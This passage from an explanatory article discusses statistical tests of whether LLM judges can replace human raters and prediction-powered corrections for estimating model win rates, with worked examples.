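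On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the claim that model judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other. GPT-4o, the best of the six there, didn't beat any of the three experts. This doesn't prove that it was worse than the experts, because most items had only two expert labels, so leaving one expert out meant there was only one opinion to compare against.

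The test is also a poor fit for experiments with many raters who each label only a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators who rated ten pairs each, far too few to test the judge against any one of them. *AltRA-Test*, by some of the same researchers, suits such cases better. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The judge passes if alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha). If human alpha is 0.40, the permitted loss is 0.06.

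With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, judges passed this test in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset. One dataset of pictures had known labels, so the test itself could be checked. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Passing the test means little when the human raters barely agree. If human alpha is 0.05, the permitted loss is 0.095, which is larger than alpha itself, so even random labels can pass. *AltRA-Test* advises against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2. This seriously limits its use for win rates, because alpha was only 0.01 to 0.12 in the paper's datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or speech. Alpha was higher, at 0.28, in MultiPref, which compares written answers.

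Researchers can also make a judge look good by choosing weak raters. For cases with only one expert, Calderon and colleagues offer a version of their test that compares how well the judge and some non-experts match the expert's labels. They acknowledge that the judge may do better simply because the non-experts are unqualified.

A judge can pass on average and still fail with one group of people. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed when *AltRA-Test* drew labels from all the annotators together. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 demographic groups tested separately. The other three, all larger commercial models, failed with Latinx annotators.

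The most important limitation for an alignment experiment is that neither version of the test accounts for which model the disagreements favour. A judge can therefore pass even if its errors favour one model enough to change the winner.

### Correcting a large judged sample with a small human one

Prediction-powered inference, the correction mentioned earlier, deals with this kind of one-sided error:

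corrected win rate = judge's rate on the large set + (raters' rate − judge's rate on the shared pairs)

In the invented experiment, this gives 62 + (55 − 64) = 53%. With *N* pairs in the large set and *n* shared pairs, the standard error is

√(Var(judge) / *N* + Var(judge − raters) / *n*)

The judge's variance is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236. The variance of the difference is the disagreement rate minus the square of the gap, 0.30 − 0.09², or 0.292. The standard error is √(0.236/2,000 + 0.292/200), or 4.0 percentage points. The 200 human votes alone would give a smaller standard error of 3.5 points.

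The plain correction makes the estimate less precise here because the judge's error is harder to measure than the win rate. A single vote in a close contest has a variance of about 0.25. Once the judge and the raters disagree on more than about a quarter of the pairs, the difference between them varies more than the votes do, and the 2,000 additional verdicts can't offset the extra variance.

Dorner and colleagues describe a better version, which takes a weighted average of the corrected win rate and the raters' own. The best weight for the corrected rate is

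λ = Cov(raters, judge) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(judge))

The covariance is the share of pairs on which both sides favour the new model minus the share expected if their choices were unrelated. This gives 0.445 − 0.55 × 0.64 = 0.093. The judge's variance on the shared pairs is 0.230, so λ = 0.093 / (1.1 × 0.230) = 0.37.

| Estimate | New model's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 62% | 1.1 points |
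| Raters alone, 200 pairs | 55% | 3.5 |
| Plain correction | 53% | 4.0 |
| Weighted correction | 54% | 3.3 |

The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 232 human votes, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts added as much precision as 32 more human votes would have. Its 95% interval runs from 48% to 61%, which includes an even split. The judge's own figure has a much smaller standard error, but that error accounts only for chance, not for the nine-point difference from the raters.

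More verdicts from the same judge would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would multiply the effective size of the human sample by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Here ρ² is 0.15, so adding verdicts to 200 human votes gives at most the precision of 236 human votes. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using only these verdicts and votes can do better.

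They also prove a more general limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most 0.5, so such a judge cannot save more than half of the human labels. For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge finds all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten correct ones, so it too is right 90% of the time. Only half of the answers it rejects are wrong, which makes it a poor guide to how often the model fails. Here ρ² is 0.44, and the human labels become at most 1.8 times as effective.

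The proof applies most naturally to tests with correct answers. In a contest between two models, it requires that the judge agree with the raters no more often than the evaluated model wins, which is rarely true when the contest is close. The invented judge agrees with the raters on 70% of pairs and the new model wins 55%, so the limit of one half doesn't strictly apply, but the actual saving is much smaller anyway, at about 14%. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving was below one half for every model.

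Larger savings are possible when judging an answer is much easier than writing it, or when a strong judge evaluates a much weaker model. Judges that give a probability instead of a plain verdict also help somewhat. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. These rates can differ between kinds of answers, which is useful if the judge is less reliable on some kinds.

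This works only if the shared pairs are drawn at random from the same population as the large set. An experimenter who collects human votes only on disputed or difficult pairs will measure the wrong average error.

The correction also assumes that the raters are right. It treats every difference between the judge and the raters as the judge's error, so if hurried raters preferred confident wrong answers, the corrected estimate for all 2,000 pairs would reproduce their mistake, and the standard error would not reflect it. The same mathematics works with other labels in place of the raters' votes, and Dorner and colleagues note that crowd workers can take the judge's place, with experts supplying the truth. If adjudication shows that the raters were often wrong, the reviewers' verdicts on a random sample of pairs are a better basis for the correction.
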